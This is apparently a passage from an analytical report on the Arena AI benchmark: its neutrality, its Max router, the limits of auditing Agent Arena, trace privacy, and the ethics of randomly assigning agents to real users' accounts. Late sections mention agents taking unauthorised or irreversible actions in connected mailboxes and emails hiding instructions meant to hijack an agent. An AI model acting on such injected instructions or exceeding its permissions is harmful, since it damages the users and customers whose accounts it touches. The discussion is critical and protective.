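Arena argues that its business depends on its neutrality. Laboratories pay for its data because buyers trust the rankings, and buyers would soon stop trusting rankings that were for sale. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), which summarises an interview with chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos, presents independence from the laboratories as the company's main defence against competitors. According to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, Arena argued when it announced the October round that fixed tests break down once models recognise them, and that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how AI behaves with real people.

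The rankings don't show an obvious bias towards named customers. Claude models took the top three places on the November Coding Index, although neither source names Anthropic as a customer. This is weak evidence because the customer lists are incomplete. OpenAI, a named customer, did well on the Alignment Index, but this could reflect the quality of its models rather than bias.

Arena could favour some models in subtler ways than changing a score, because it decides which signals count, how to define them and when to retire them. The redefinition of steerability was justified, but it also favoured the newest frontier models, some of which come from Arena's customers. Arena could protect itself by announcing each new definition before calculating who gains. It could also have an outside committee approve the changes.

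Angelopoulos also argues in the interview that tens of millions of votes make it structurally difficult to overfit. More votes do make it harder to win by luck or with a few fake accounts, but they also show more clearly what users like, which a developer needs to know to train for it.

Arena also has its own product to promote. *Introducing Max* describes a router, a program that sends each request to the model most likely to answer it well. Arena built Max from more than 5 million user votes, entered it in battles under the codename theta-hat and reported that it came first overall with a score of 1500. Arena then made a version of Max the default in its ordinary chat. In October 2026, it released a version for agents and claimed frontier performance in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost than top models.

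Max learned from past votes which model people prefer for each kind of request, so its success with voters isn't suspicious in itself. On fixed benchmarks, it only matched the leading models. Arena hadn't optimised it for those tests, but the difference suggests that part of its lead with voters comes from training on their preferences. The current policy limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models", which should exclude a router like Max. Arena still has an interest in the result because it builds Max, runs the test and reports the score.

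### What outsiders can check

Arena has published the code for its ranking pipeline, Arena-Rank, and a fraction of its votes, and concludes that anyone can audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the method by running the code on the released votes, but reproducing an exact published score would require all the votes behind it.

Agent Arena is harder to audit because most of the judgement happens before the ranking formula is applied. A labelling model has to decide whether a message is a complaint or whether a failed command was the agent's fault. Arena's changelog links to technical definitions of steerability and Bash Reliability, but even the recalculated scores Arena has promised wouldn't show whether the model applied those definitions correctly. Checking that would require the traces, the labelling prompt and the exact version of the model. Arena does not commit in its data policy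 to releasing any of these.

There are good reasons to withhold traces. The bakery's traces could contain customers' addresses, sales figures and a loan application. Arena uses software to remove personal and sensitive data before sharing conversations, but the street and opening hours may still identify the shop after its name is deleted. Heavy editing can also destroy evidence. If Arena removes the contents of a customer list, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent damaged the list.

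Arena could release one row per session with the model, its probability of being assigned, the date and the outcome on each signal, but none of the session's text. Outsiders could then recalculate the scores, try other weights and check how many sessions have no feedback. Independent auditors could check the labels on a random sample of traces, working on Arena's computers. Arena could also ask some users for permission to publish their sessions as examples, as *SWE-chat* did with its developers. Publishing the labeller's prompt raises no privacy problem, though it would make the labeller easier to game.

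Wang and colleagues made the Computer Agent Arena platform open source, so another team can run the same kind of test with its own users. A second ranking with similar results would be stronger evidence than a recalculation of the first, but recruiting enough users is expensive.

### Users as test subjects

Agent Mode users get a capable agent for free, and their sessions become part of a product that Arena sells. Singh and colleagues made a similar complaint about Chatbot Arena, where companies appeared to benefit most from volunteers' feedback. Many users may consider this a fair exchange, but to judge it they need to know that a randomly chosen model will do the work, that its name stays hidden and that its developer may receive the conversation. A business owner who trusts one AI company with her accounts may not trust another, and she can't choose which company's model she gets.

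At launch, an agent's mistakes had few effects outside the session. A member of the launch team told users on the Product Hunt page *Agent Mode on Arena* that the agent could act only in a sandbox. Users can now let it change their GitHub repositories, and since 27 October Arena has also let it read from and act in Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar, the database service Supabase and other accounts.

A mistake in those accounts can't always be undone. If the agent emails the wrong price list to every customer, the owner may have no way to recall it. If 5% of the launch week's 128,244 sessions had involved a connected mailbox, and agents had sent a harmful email in one in a thousand of those, about six sessions that week would have included one. Emails can also contain hidden instructions intended to hijack an agent, a risk that hardly arises when the agent works only on files the owner has chosen.

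Randomly assigning models to users' tasks also raises an ethical problem. To measure a weak model, the evaluator has to give it real work, even after earlier sessions suggest that it makes more mistakes. Doctors running a trial would stop giving patients a treatment that had proved clearly worse. An evaluator could first test each model with fake mailboxes and let only those that pass use real ones. The evaluator could also require the user's confirmation before the agent sends, deletes or publishes anything.

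Both precautions would affect the ranking. If only some models can use connected accounts, those sessions need to be compared separately, because they may involve harder work than the rest. Confirmations would prevent some of the unauthorised actions that the Alignment Index is meant to count, although the evaluator could still record what the agent had asked to do.

The owner can at least decide whether to connect her mailbox, but her customers have no say in it. The agent may read their messages and pass them to a company whose name even the owner doesn't know.
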